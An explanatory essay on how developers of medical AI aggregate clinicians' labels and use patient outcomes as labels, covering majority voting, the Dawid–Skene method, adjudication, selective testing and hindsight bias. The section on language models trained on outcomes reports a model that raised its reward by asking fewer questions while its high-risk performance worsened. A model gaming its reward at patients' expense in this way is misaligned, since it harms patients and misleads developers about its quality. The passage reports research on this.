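A reviewer who has settled on heart failure may never think of an embolism, but a colleague reading the same case might. Developers therefore often ask several clinicians to label each case. They take a majority vote, have the clinicians discuss the case until they agree, let a senior clinician settle disagreements, or keep all the labels. How well these methods work depends mostly on whether the clinicians make mistakes on the same cases.

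### A majority of three

When three physicians are each right 80% of the time and err independently, as in the earlier chest-pain example, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Now suppose that a fifth of the cases contain a misleading anchor, such as "probable flare-up" in the summary of a patient who has a clot. Each physician judges 92.5% of the ordinary cases correctly but only 30% of the anchored ones, which is still 80% overall. The majority vote does very well on the ordinary cases but worse than a single physician on the anchored ones, because most physicians get those cases wrong.

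| Reviewers | All errors independent | Ordinary cases | Anchored cases | Ordinary and anchored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 92.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 98.4% | 21.6% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 16.3% | 83.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | over 99.9% | 9.9% | 82.0% |

Increasing the panel from three reviewers to nine triples the cost and slightly lowers accuracy. A very large panel would get every ordinary case right and every anchored case wrong, so it would be no more accurate than one physician. The same calculation applies to the three-physician votes that Lyu and colleagues collected, though nobody knows how many of their cases contained an anchor.

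Three physicians split on 63% of the anchored cases but only 21% of the ordinary ones, so anchored cases make up 43% of all the splits. A developer who stores only the winning label loses this sign of possible anchoring. Some studies drop the most disputed cases entirely. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes on a five-step scale, and the researchers discarded any eye that received three different grades. The remaining eyes are probably easier to grade than those clinicians usually see.

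### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each reviewer's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Their data included anaesthetists' ratings of the health of 45 patients before surgery. The usual procedure has four steps:

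1. Guess the true label of every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with these guesses, and estimate how often that reviewer gives each label for each true diagnosis.
3. Recalculate the probability of each diagnosis in every case, giving more weight to reviewers who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The third step multiplies the reviewers' votes together, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out:

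probability of a diagnosis ∝ how common it is × the chance of each reviewer's label if that diagnosis is true

Suppose embolism and heart failure are equally common. One reviewer, who is right 95% of the time, says "embolism", and two who are each right 70% of the time say "heart failure". The odds of embolism are (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70)², or about 3.5 to 1, so the method selects embolism despite the majority vote.

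The Dawid–Skene method can recover more true labels than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. The gap was wider when the annotators' error rates depended on the true category, with majority voting recovering 79.4% and Dawid–Skene 88.1%.

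That second result matters for medicine because it means the method can correct some errors that reviewers share. Suppose 20% of patients have an embolism, and each reviewer recognises it in only 40% of those patients but wrongly diagnoses it in 2% of the others. If only one of three reviewers diagnoses an embolism, the majority label is "no embolism", yet the probability of an embolism is about 65%. Once the method has estimated these error rates, it labels the case an embolism.

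But this works only if the reviewers miss embolisms independently. The formula assumes that, among patients with the same true diagnosis, one reviewer's label does not help predict another's. A misleading note in the case summary breaks this assumption because it pushes every reviewer towards the same mistake in the same patients.

The anchored example shows how wrong the estimates can then be, assuming that the two diagnoses are equally common and that misleading notes favour each equally often. Any two reviewers agree on 80.5% of cases. Independent reviewers would each have to be right 89% of the time to agree that often, so the method estimates each reviewer's accuracy at 89% when it is really 80%. When all three agree, it gives their label a 99.8% probability of being right, although 9.7% of those labels are wrong. Since the reviewers look equally reliable, the method always chooses the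 majority's label, and only 83.0% of its labels are right. With three reviewers and two labels, the model also fits the votes exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example with three model graders, two of which tend to make the same mistakes because they share training data. A method that assumes the graders err independently chooses the wrong label, even when it uses the correct error rate for each grader. The paper proposes modelling the dependence directly.

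The same pattern of votes could also come from reviewers who are usually right about embolism or, with the two diagnoses swapped, from reviewers who are usually wrong about it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that the analyst has to rule out the second possibility by assumption, for example by specifying a reviewer who does better than chance. Pullin and his co-authors build in a mild assumption of this kind, that reviewers are correct about 60% of the time. That is reasonable across a whole dataset, but on the anchored cases the reviewers are correct only 30% of the time.

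### Discussion until the reviewers agree

Reviewers who discuss a case can exchange evidence as well as votes. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested this on photographs of the retina in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which the researchers treated as correct.

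Working alone, the specialists each identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote identified 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion. Discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. If the consensus was right, voting had left a bias toward milder grades, which discussion corrected.

A comparison with a separate panel of ophthalmologists suggests why. The panel's majority decision differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. In 36% of these, the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that a reviewer who has spotted them can point out in discussion. In another 20%, the disagreement was over whether a mark was real or came from something like dust on the lens. Discussion also revealed that some specialists had misunderstood the rules and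 had been using a different distance to decide whether deposits near the centre of the retina required referral.

The specialists' misses look close to independent. If they had been fully independent, a majority vote would have found about 86.7% of the moderate or worse cases, and it actually found 88.1%. But this check cannot detect signs of disease that all three specialists missed. They agreed on those photographs and so did not discuss them, and the mistaken grades became part of the standard.

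Krause and colleagues also conclude that a small set of adjudicated grades can substantially improve a model. They used adjudicated photographs, equal in number to about 0.22% of the training set, to make design choices. The score for separating moderate or worse disease from the rest, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. However, the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different architecture, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adjudication. Adjudication had a clearer effect on testing, since the same improvement looked smaller, from 0.952 to 0.986, when measured against the majority's grades instead of the adjudicated ones.

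Discussion is slow, and the group may just adopt its most confident member's view. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had panels of retina specialists settle their disagreements remotely, at different times, through a software tool. The grades from four panels agreed closely with those from in-person discussion (kappa 0.92 to 0.96). If discussion mainly spread the most confident member's view, different panels should have reached different answers more often. The panels could still have shared mistakes that retina specialists learn in training.

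Evidence from skin biopsies is less reassuring. In the randomised trial *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists diagnosed the same set of biopsies twice, at least a year apart. For some cases in the second round, they saw a colleague's diagnosis that was more or less severe than their own first one. They were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own diagnosis after seeing a more severe one as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to lower it after seeing a milder one (1.19 to 1.59).

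Moving towards a colleague's opinion can be sensible, since the colleague may have noticed something the specialist missed. But the opinions also drew specialists away from correct diagnoses, and the results were similar among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. The specialists in this trial saw only the colleague's opinion, without the reasons for it. Asking for those reasons in a real discussion might have protected them from this error or, if the colleague was persuasive, made it more likely.

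The retinal and skin studies together suggest that discussion helps most when a dissenter has evidence to show the others. A breathless patient with a misleading summary may not have had a scan yet, in which case a lone reviewer who suspects a clot can argue only that someone should order a scan. In the earlier example, two of the three reviewers are wrong in 70% of the splits on anchored cases, so the reviewer who is right would usually have to persuade two colleagues.

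In that example, 93.1% of all labels would be right if discussion settled every split correctly. If the group always followed its initial majority, the figure would stay at 83.0%, and it would fall below that if confident reviewers persuaded colleagues who had been right. Discussion could not correct the remaining 6.9% of cases, in which all three reviewers agreed on the wrong label, because the panel would discuss only its disagreements.

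### A senior reviewer who decides

A cheaper method is to have two people label each case and ask a third only when they disagree. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, did this with two optometrists and a senior retina specialist. The optometrists could not see each other's grades.

If the senior reviewer labels the case independently and is no more accurate than the other two, the result is identical to a majority vote of three. This saves work because the third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens in 19.5% of cases in the anchored example. A more accurate senior reviewer helps only with those cases. Even one who was never wrong would raise overall accuracy to just under 90%, because the first two reviewers would already have agreed on the wrong label in about 10% of cases.

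The person who breaks ties can also strongly influence the dataset. For most of the German benchmark MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each question and brought in a tenth panel member when the pair had no majority on at least one answer. That physician voted independently and settled 2,537 of the 2,770 unresolved labels. A third vote will nearly always break a tie between "correct" and "incorrect", so the high proportion settled does not show that the decisions were right. The 2,537 labels are 14% of that part of the benchmark, and any consistent habit of the tenth physician could affect all of them.

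Relying on a senior reviewer also carries risks. In the case of the woman with tuberculosis, the attending physician dismissed the juniors' suggestion of a lung disease. A senior reviewer who reads the juniors' labels before deciding may be influenced by them, as the skin specialists were by a colleague's diagnosis.

Some studies treat a machine's agreement as a second opinion. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the graders in a national screening programme. When the algorithm and the grader gave an image the same severity and specialists had not adjudicated it, the researchers accepted that grade as correct. They therefore counted any mistake the two shared on those images as a correct answer for both.

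### When reviewers disagree about what is good

Voting, discussion and a senior decision are all based on the assumption that there is a right answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then used eight five-point scales to score 360 model answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and psychosis. Their agreement was poor on every scale, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295.

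Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the model's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a score of 2, later explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities: avoiding direct harm, keeping the person willing to seek help, and fitting the advice to the person's culture.

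Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not resolve such differences. To reach agreement, one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care, and the final label would show only that the group had conformed. This argument is convincing for the reminder about AI, because no test or scan could settle what a chatbot ought to say.

The evidence that clinical philosophy explains the rest of the disagreement is weaker. Only one psychiatrist represents each of the three philosophies, and the interviews took place after the scoring. The claim that the third psychiatrist was the strictest also depends on which way the harm scales run. The paper first says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but then takes this psychiatrist's high harm scores to mean that the answers seemed more dangerous.

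Jafari and colleagues also say that a larger panel could not resolve the disagreement, but by their own figures, averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall correlation from 0.269 to 0.525. By the standard formula, averaging the scores of ten psychiatrists who differed in the same way would raise it to about 0.79. The average would therefore be stable, but it would be a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse. Some of the disagreement would also have disappeared if the psychiatrists had chosen between answers instead of scoring them, because a psychiatrist who is strict enough to give nearly every answer a 2 would still rank pairs of answers in much the same way.

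Clinicians can also disagree about which values a decision involves. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 draft clinical dilemmas and kept 50 that physicians approved, about half of them after edits. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Each option is tagged as promoting, violating or not affecting each of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and fairness.

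Eight physicians then tagged the cases again, two or three to a case, without seeing the original tags or one another's. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59.0% of the tags. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought an option left a value unaffected and the other did not. They chose opposite tags in the remaining 17%, or about 7% of all comparisons. The physicians agreed more often with the original tags (70%). However, they had helped to build or approve the benchmark, so physicians new to the cases might agree less.

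### Keeping every label

For questions like these, a developer can keep every reviewer's label. Chandak and colleagues did so with a separate panel of 25 physicians, each of whom chose an option in every dilemma. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes. With majority labels, a 14–11 split would have looked the same as a unanimous vote. The researchers also asked language models each question ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases, including many that divided the physicians.

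Jafari and colleagues suggest recording each reviewer's approach to care alongside the scores, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for a more cautious answer or human review. Using disagreement this way would also help with factual errors. If ten reviewers labelled an anchored case from the earlier example, about three would be right on average, and a 7–3 split is a better reason to re-examine the case than the label "flare-up" alone.

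Measuring disagreement among reviewers well requires many labels per case. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) measured how well models learned which items people disagree about. Three labels per item gave about half of the full result (51%), while 20 gave 89%. The paper also found that the Dawid–Skene method hinders this learning because it assumes one true answer and treats disagreement as error. Most developers could not pay 20 physicians to label every case, but they could do so for a sample.

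Keeping every label does not remove a shared error. If an anchor misleads all 25 physicians, they will vote 25–0, as they would on an easy case.

### Blinding and mixed panels

To reduce shared errors, a developer has to make the reviewers less alike, or at least change what they see. If reviewers can't see one another's labels, one person's mistake won't spread to the rest. The researchers who ran the skin biopsy trial recommend this for anyone who wants an independent second opinion, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). But hiding labels doesn't stop a misleading summary from influencing every reviewer who reads it. To prevent that, the developer would have to hide the suggested diagnosis.

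Changing a single reviewer can make a large difference. In the table below, the first two reviewers behave as before, and only the third changes.

| Third reviewer | Majority right on anchored cases | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by the anchor like the others | 21.6% | 83.0% |
| From another specialty, right on 80% of both kinds of case | 42.6% | 85.9% |
| Does not see the suggested diagnosis, right on 92.5% of both kinds | 47.9% | 88.3% |

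The reviewer from another specialty is no more accurate than the others, at 80% overall, but improves the majority vote more by making mistakes on different cases. If none of the three saw the suggestion and all reached 92.5%, the majority would be right 98.4% of the time. These are best-case figures, because a suggested diagnosis is often correct and reviewers who cannot see it may do worse on patients it would have helped.

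It is also uncertain whether clinicians from different specialties make sufficiently different mistakes. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* examined 240 skin samples and found the fewest misclassifications when all the reviewers had specialist training in skin pathology. General pathologists did worst. For some early melanomas, no combination of reviewers helped much. When a diagnosis requires specialised knowledge, reviewers from outside the specialty may make more mistakes as well as different ones.

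A panel of different specialists is most promising when they all know the disease but see it in different patients. For a breathless patient, a cardiologist, a lung specialist and an emergency physician should all be able to recognise an embolism, and a note about heart failure may not mislead all three equally. A developer could test this by giving the same cases, some with a misleading note, to this panel and to a panel of three cardiologists, then counting how often all three members of each panel make the same mistake.

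## Labels tied to patient outcomes

An outcome-linked label is based on a confirming test or what later happened to the patient, rather than on clinicians' opinions. It can therefore expose an error that every member of a panel shares, however the developer assembled the panel. For example, a scan may show a clot in a patient whom three cardiologists had all misdiagnosed with heart failure.

Simpler medical tools have long relied on patient outcomes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 US hospitals. The records showed whether each patient died or had a complication, so the calculator's developers could check every prediction against what happened.

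### Building a label from health records

Turning a health record into a label takes several decisions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) had to make them in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of how physicians tested for heart attacks across 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015.

The developer first chooses an outcome to use as the label. The definitive test for a blocked heart artery is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. This label is easy to find in the records, but it depends partly on a cardiologist's decision to treat.

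The outcome also needs a time window. They allowed 10 days after the visit for testing and treatment. For untested patients, they looked for signs of a missed heart attack within 30 days: a later diagnosis confirmed by a blood test, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. A shorter window would miss patients who deteriorate slowly, while a longer one would include more illness that began after the visit.

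Next, the developer has to link each visit to later records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer got death records from a national file, but could see other events only if the patient returned to the same health system. A patient who had a heart attack and went to a different hospital would look healthy in their data. Malpractice claims, another source, mostly involve serious harm and leave out patients who lack the money or knowledge to sue (Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt, 2024, *Framing diagnostic error*).

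Developers have to exclude some patients because their outcomes would be misleading as labels. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded people aged 80 or over, people with conditions that have a poor prognosis, such as advanced cancer, and people with a recent known blockage. Physicians may have good reasons not to test someone who is too frail for treatment. But a developer who makes the same exclusions will have no outcome labels for these patients.

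The case text given to a language model must also include only what was known at the point where the model would have to answer. Mullainathan and Obermeyer gave their algorithm only what was known on arrival, and left out physicians' notes partly because physicians can finish them after the visit. A note that mentions the scan result would give away the answer. A misleading phrase such as "probable flare-up" can stay, because a model trained on enough confirmed diagnoses could learn how often the phrase is right.

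### Errors that outcomes exposed

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict the results of heart tests from 16,405 facts about each patient. They used it to pick out groups of patients, then checked what had happened to those patients instead of assuming that the algorithm was right when it disagreed with physicians.

Physicians tested too many patients at low risk and too few at high risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life gained. Yet physicians tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk fifth. The cutoff for that fifth is based on the risk of tested patients, so it holds far fewer than a fifth of all visits. In the riskiest group of untested patients, 15.6% had a serious cardiac event or died within 30 days, well above the risk of about 2% at which clinical rules recommend considering a test. This group was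 only 0.15% of the untested.

Among high-risk patients who had neither a heart test nor an electrocardiogram (ECG), 4.3% had an event. An ECG is a cheap and harmless recording of the heart's electrical activity, so physicians who recognised the danger would usually have ordered one, even if they had decided that these patients were too ill to treat.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts, since some emergency teams test more than others. High-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of roughly a third. This is suspiciously large given how little testing rates differed. On a Monday evening, for example, teams tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients in the tenth of shifts with the most testing and 16.8% in the tenth with the least.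 If those three extra tests per 100 patients were the whole explanation, most of them would have had to prevent a death. Using another model, the researchers estimate much more variation between shifts, which makes the result easier to believe, but the shifts may also have differed in other ways.

The physicians' errors had a common direction: they gave too much weight to typical symptoms, especially chest pain. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, compared with 224 for the model that best predicted test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found similar over- and under-testing in insurance records of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients. If these physicians had labelled cases by whether the patient needed a test, a majority vote would probably still have given chest pain too much weight.

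Patients can also report the outcome themselves. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations, and Black patients report more pain than others. US researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain each patient reported, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), and the network's predictions accounted for 43% (33% to 56%).

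The X-rays evidently contained signs related to pain that the scale does not capture. Two radiologists who applied the scale perfectly would have agreed with each other and still missed those signs. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, who were grading arthritis rather than predicting pain. The researchers could not say which features the network used, and its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. The network also reduced the racial gap less when its training data included no Black patients.

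### Language models scored and trained on outcomes

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, on patients with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of 98 patients (90%). The first diagnosis on the list matched for 55 (56%).

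Only 46 of the 98 final diagnoses were based on a diagnostic test. For the other 52, the internists had to rely on a clinician's judgment, often because the illness had cleared up by itself. Relying on judgment weakens these labels because the clinic had sent AMIE's list of diagnoses to the treating clinician before the appointment. In 16 of 60 survey responses, the clinician had not had a chance to read the list. In the other cases, a clinician who accepted AMIE's suggestion without testing it could have made it the final diagnosis, and AMIE would have been scored as correct. AMIE tended to match the final diagnosis more often when there was no test, but those illnesses may have been easier to diagnose.

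*SymptomAI* (2026) reports a larger comparison of 517 cases. Clinicians checked lists of possible diagnoses against a reference diagnosis without knowing whether a chatbot or another clinician had written each list. The chatbot's top five diagnoses included the reference diagnosis more often than the other clinicians' did (odds ratio 2.56).

Developers have also begun to train language models on diagnoses. *MedAction* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that was rewarded for reaching the correct diagnosis. It was also rewarded for ordering a documented test, but only if its leading diagnosis did not then move further from the truth. The model reached accuracies of 0.77 and 0.73 on two sets of cases. Its leading diagnosis moved further from the truth after 4.6% of tests, compared with 15.2% under a simpler reward for ordering the same tests as the record. This kind of reward addresses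 how a model interprets evidence, which is where confirmation bias occurs.

Rewarding a model only for the final diagnosis may not teach it to gather evidence well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained models on simulated patients whose true condition the software knew. In diagnosis, models did better when they were also rewarded for questions that reduced uncertainty. When a model had already learned to question patients carefully, further training raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but its performance on high-risk cases got worse. This looks much like premature closure, even though the reward included no clinician's opinion. The training also did not reliably fix rare gaps in behaviour that a model had learned from biased examples, so a developer cannot count on outcome rewards to remove anchoring learned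 earlier from clinicians' answers.

Treatment is harder to reward, because often no single choice is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), Chen, Franco Valiente and Ishiyama based rewards on clinicians' decisions in real patients' records. Their model's average reward rose by about 80% and exceeded GPT-5.2's by 19%. But this reward measures how closely the model matches those clinicians, including any habits they share. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes an approach for liver cancer that rewards a model both for following treatment guidelines and for predicting survival, though only the survival reward depends on what happened to the patient.

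Another option is to train on the patient's whole later course. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) applied this approach to a model that generates future entries in a health record, with rewards that account for when events happen. The training improved the model's predictions, but the researchers used a single dataset and no clinician checked the results.

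### Patients whom nobody tested

A clot can be confirmed from a patient's record only if someone looked for it. This is called the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions about whom to test determine which patients have a label, and those decisions may contain the same error that the label is meant to expose.

Suppose 2,000 patients come to hospital short of breath, and half of them have "heart failure" written in their case summaries. In each half, 50 patients have a clot. Physicians who read "heart failure" anchor on it and order a scan only when other signs of a clot are strong.

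| | Summary names heart failure | Summary does not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a clot | 50 | 50 |
| Patients scanned | 60 | 200 |
| Clots found | 20 | 40 |
| Apparent risk if everyone without a scan counts as clot-free | 2% | 4% |
| Apparent risk among scanned patients only | 33% | 20% |
| True risk | 5% | 5% |

If the developer counts everyone without a scan as clot-free, a model learns to associate the words "heart failure" with half the risk of a clot. It has learned the physicians' anchoring from labels that look objective. If the developer instead drops the patients without scans, the model makes the opposite error and associates the same words with a higher risk, because physicians who had anchored on heart failure scanned only the most alarming cases.

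Following the patients for longer helps. If 25 of the 30 missed clots in the first group and 8 of the 10 in the second are diagnosed within 30 days, the apparent risks become 4.5% and 4.8%, close to the true risks. The 30-day diagnoses also revealed the gap in the triage-note study. But longer follow-up works only for diseases that soon become apparent, in patients who come back.

Physicians also test some kinds of patients less than others. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues gave Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners a written case of abdominal pain and randomly varied the patient's medical history. When the history included a functional disorder, such as irritable bowel syndrome, 75% ordered an ultrasound to rule out appendicitis, compared with 94% when it didn't. If physicians behave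 this way in practice, hospital records will contain too few confirmed cases of appendicitis among patients with functional disorders, and a model trained on those records could learn that these patients seldom get appendicitis.

Predicting untested patients' results from those of tested patients is risky. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer applied their algorithm to untested high-risk patients, its predictions implied 2,738 positive tests, about ten times the 266 that physicians had found. Physicians had information that the algorithm lacked. Where ECG recordings were available, adding them lowered the predicted risk for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The researchers therefore relied on later events instead of predicted test results.

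A model trained only on tested patients can rank untested patients in reverse order of risk. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read ECGs from patients who had undergone catheterisation and predict who would need a stent or bypass. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days. Scores below 0.5 mean that patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events.

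Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how physicians choose whom to test. Some heart disease hardly shows on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG is likely to undergo catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat normal recordings as a sign of disease.

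Results from a second set of models support this account. The researchers trained each model on a Chinese collection of 19,955 ECGs, using a different diagnosis as the label for each. Models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested American patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which often does not show on an ECG, scored 0.310.

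Frailty among untested patients could also explain part of the reversal. The models learned to predict treatment, but the researchers judged them on later events, including deaths. Physicians may have considered some patients too frail to test, and frail patients die for many reasons. The dataset excludes some patients who were unsuitable for testing, but 12.7% of the untested visits still led to an event, which means many of the untested patients were seriously ill.

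In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct for selective testing by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested ones. This worked only when the weights used the hidden information behind the physicians' decisions as well as the model's inputs. A language model given the whole case has more of that information than an ECG model, but still lacks the physician's view of how ill the patient looked. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes estimating the missing labels by expectation–maximisation, the type of iterative estimation that Dawid and Skene used for reviewers' errors. The safest labels would come from hospitals where a protocol sends every patient of a certain kind for the test, whatever the physician suspects.

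### When treatment changes the outcome

Even when the record contains an outcome, it may not show whether the clinician's judgment was correct. For example, doctors try to predict whether patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest will wake. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies. Nobody knows whether the patient would have woken with continued life support, but the death seems to confirm the prediction.

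*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,429 of 2,497 patients (57%) had no usable label, because doctors had limited treatment or because another fatal event, such as organ failure, came first. A model that counts all these deaths as failures to recover largely learns when doctors limit treatment. If doctors are too pessimistic about some kind of patient and limit treatment as a result, the deaths that follow will appear to confirm their prediction.

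For patients whose doctors had stopped treatment, the researchers used estimates from three to five experts of the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. When they trained their model to match the experts more closely, it generally became less accurate on patients whose outcome was known. This does not show that the experts were wrong, because the two groups of patients differ, and nobody can observe whether the first group would have recovered. The experts may also share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment. A developer who uses these estimates is again relying on clinicians' opinions, in the cases where an outcome would have been most useful.

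Outcome labels can make good advice look like a false alarm when treatment succeeds. Suppose a model tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and prompt treatment prevents lasting harm. If the label records only deaths and permanent injuries, the patient appears never to have needed the ambulance.

### Good advice, bad luck and questions without outcomes

A good decision can have a bad outcome. If a doctor correctly judges that 100 patients each have a 1% risk of a clot and sends them all home, one of them will probably have a clot. This kind of random error does limited damage in training, because a model that sees many similar patients can learn that the risk is about 1%.

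Even when labels come from patient outcomes, rewarding a model only for correct diagnoses can teach it to give bad advice. Suppose that ten breathless patients look alike, but nine have a flare-up of heart failure and one has a clot. A model that earns a point for each correct diagnosis scores highest by diagnosing a flare-up every time, which earns nine points out of ten. Yet the best advice may be to scan all ten. A rule that calls for a test at a 2% risk treats a missed case as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary test. If each unnecessary scan counts as one unit of harm, scanning everyone does 9 units of harm and scanning nobody does 49. The outcome shows who had the clot, but a person has to decide how much worse it is to miss one, and clinicians may share a bias about that too.

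Much of what medical chatbots write has no patient outcome to check it against. HealthBench's synthetic conversations, for example, involve no real patients. Even with real patients, no test result shows whether an explanation was clear or a warning was too blunt. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI-written visit note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The omission is a fault either way, but it could show up in the patient's outcome only if the pain returns. They conclude that the standard for open-ended text like this has to be clinicians' review of each answer against the source evidence.

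### Reviewers who know how the case ended

A developer might try to combine the two kinds of label by telling reviewers what happened to the patient. This could correct a reviewer's anchoring, but it introduces hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias, which makes a decision seem worse because the patient did badly.

Plaum and colleagues asked 191 physicians to rate the care in four written cases, chosen to range from excellent to poor care. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned each physician to read about a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome.

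| Physicians who rated the care as adequate | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Physicians who knew of a bad outcome condemned good care in the abdominal case, and some who knew of a good outcome excused poor care in the chest-pain case. Physicians who did not know the outcome avoided both mistakes. In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Hindsight bias followed a similar pattern. Physicians put the chance of a bad outcome in the abdominal case at 15% when they did not know the outcome and at 32% when they knew it was bad.

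Supervisors who train doctors show the same tendency. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 supervisors to grade residents in six written cases. In one, a resident treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering an embolism. The patient either recovered or turned out to have an embolism, and nothing else in the case changed. Across the six cases, the same reasoning received an average grade of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, which is below the pass mark of 6.

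Every group in the experiment saw an outcome, so it does not show which grade was fairer. The resident had overlooked a dangerous possibility in both versions, so the lower grade may have been fairer. Having supervisors write feedback and then grade again made no significant difference, which suggests that asking reviewers to reflect is not enough.

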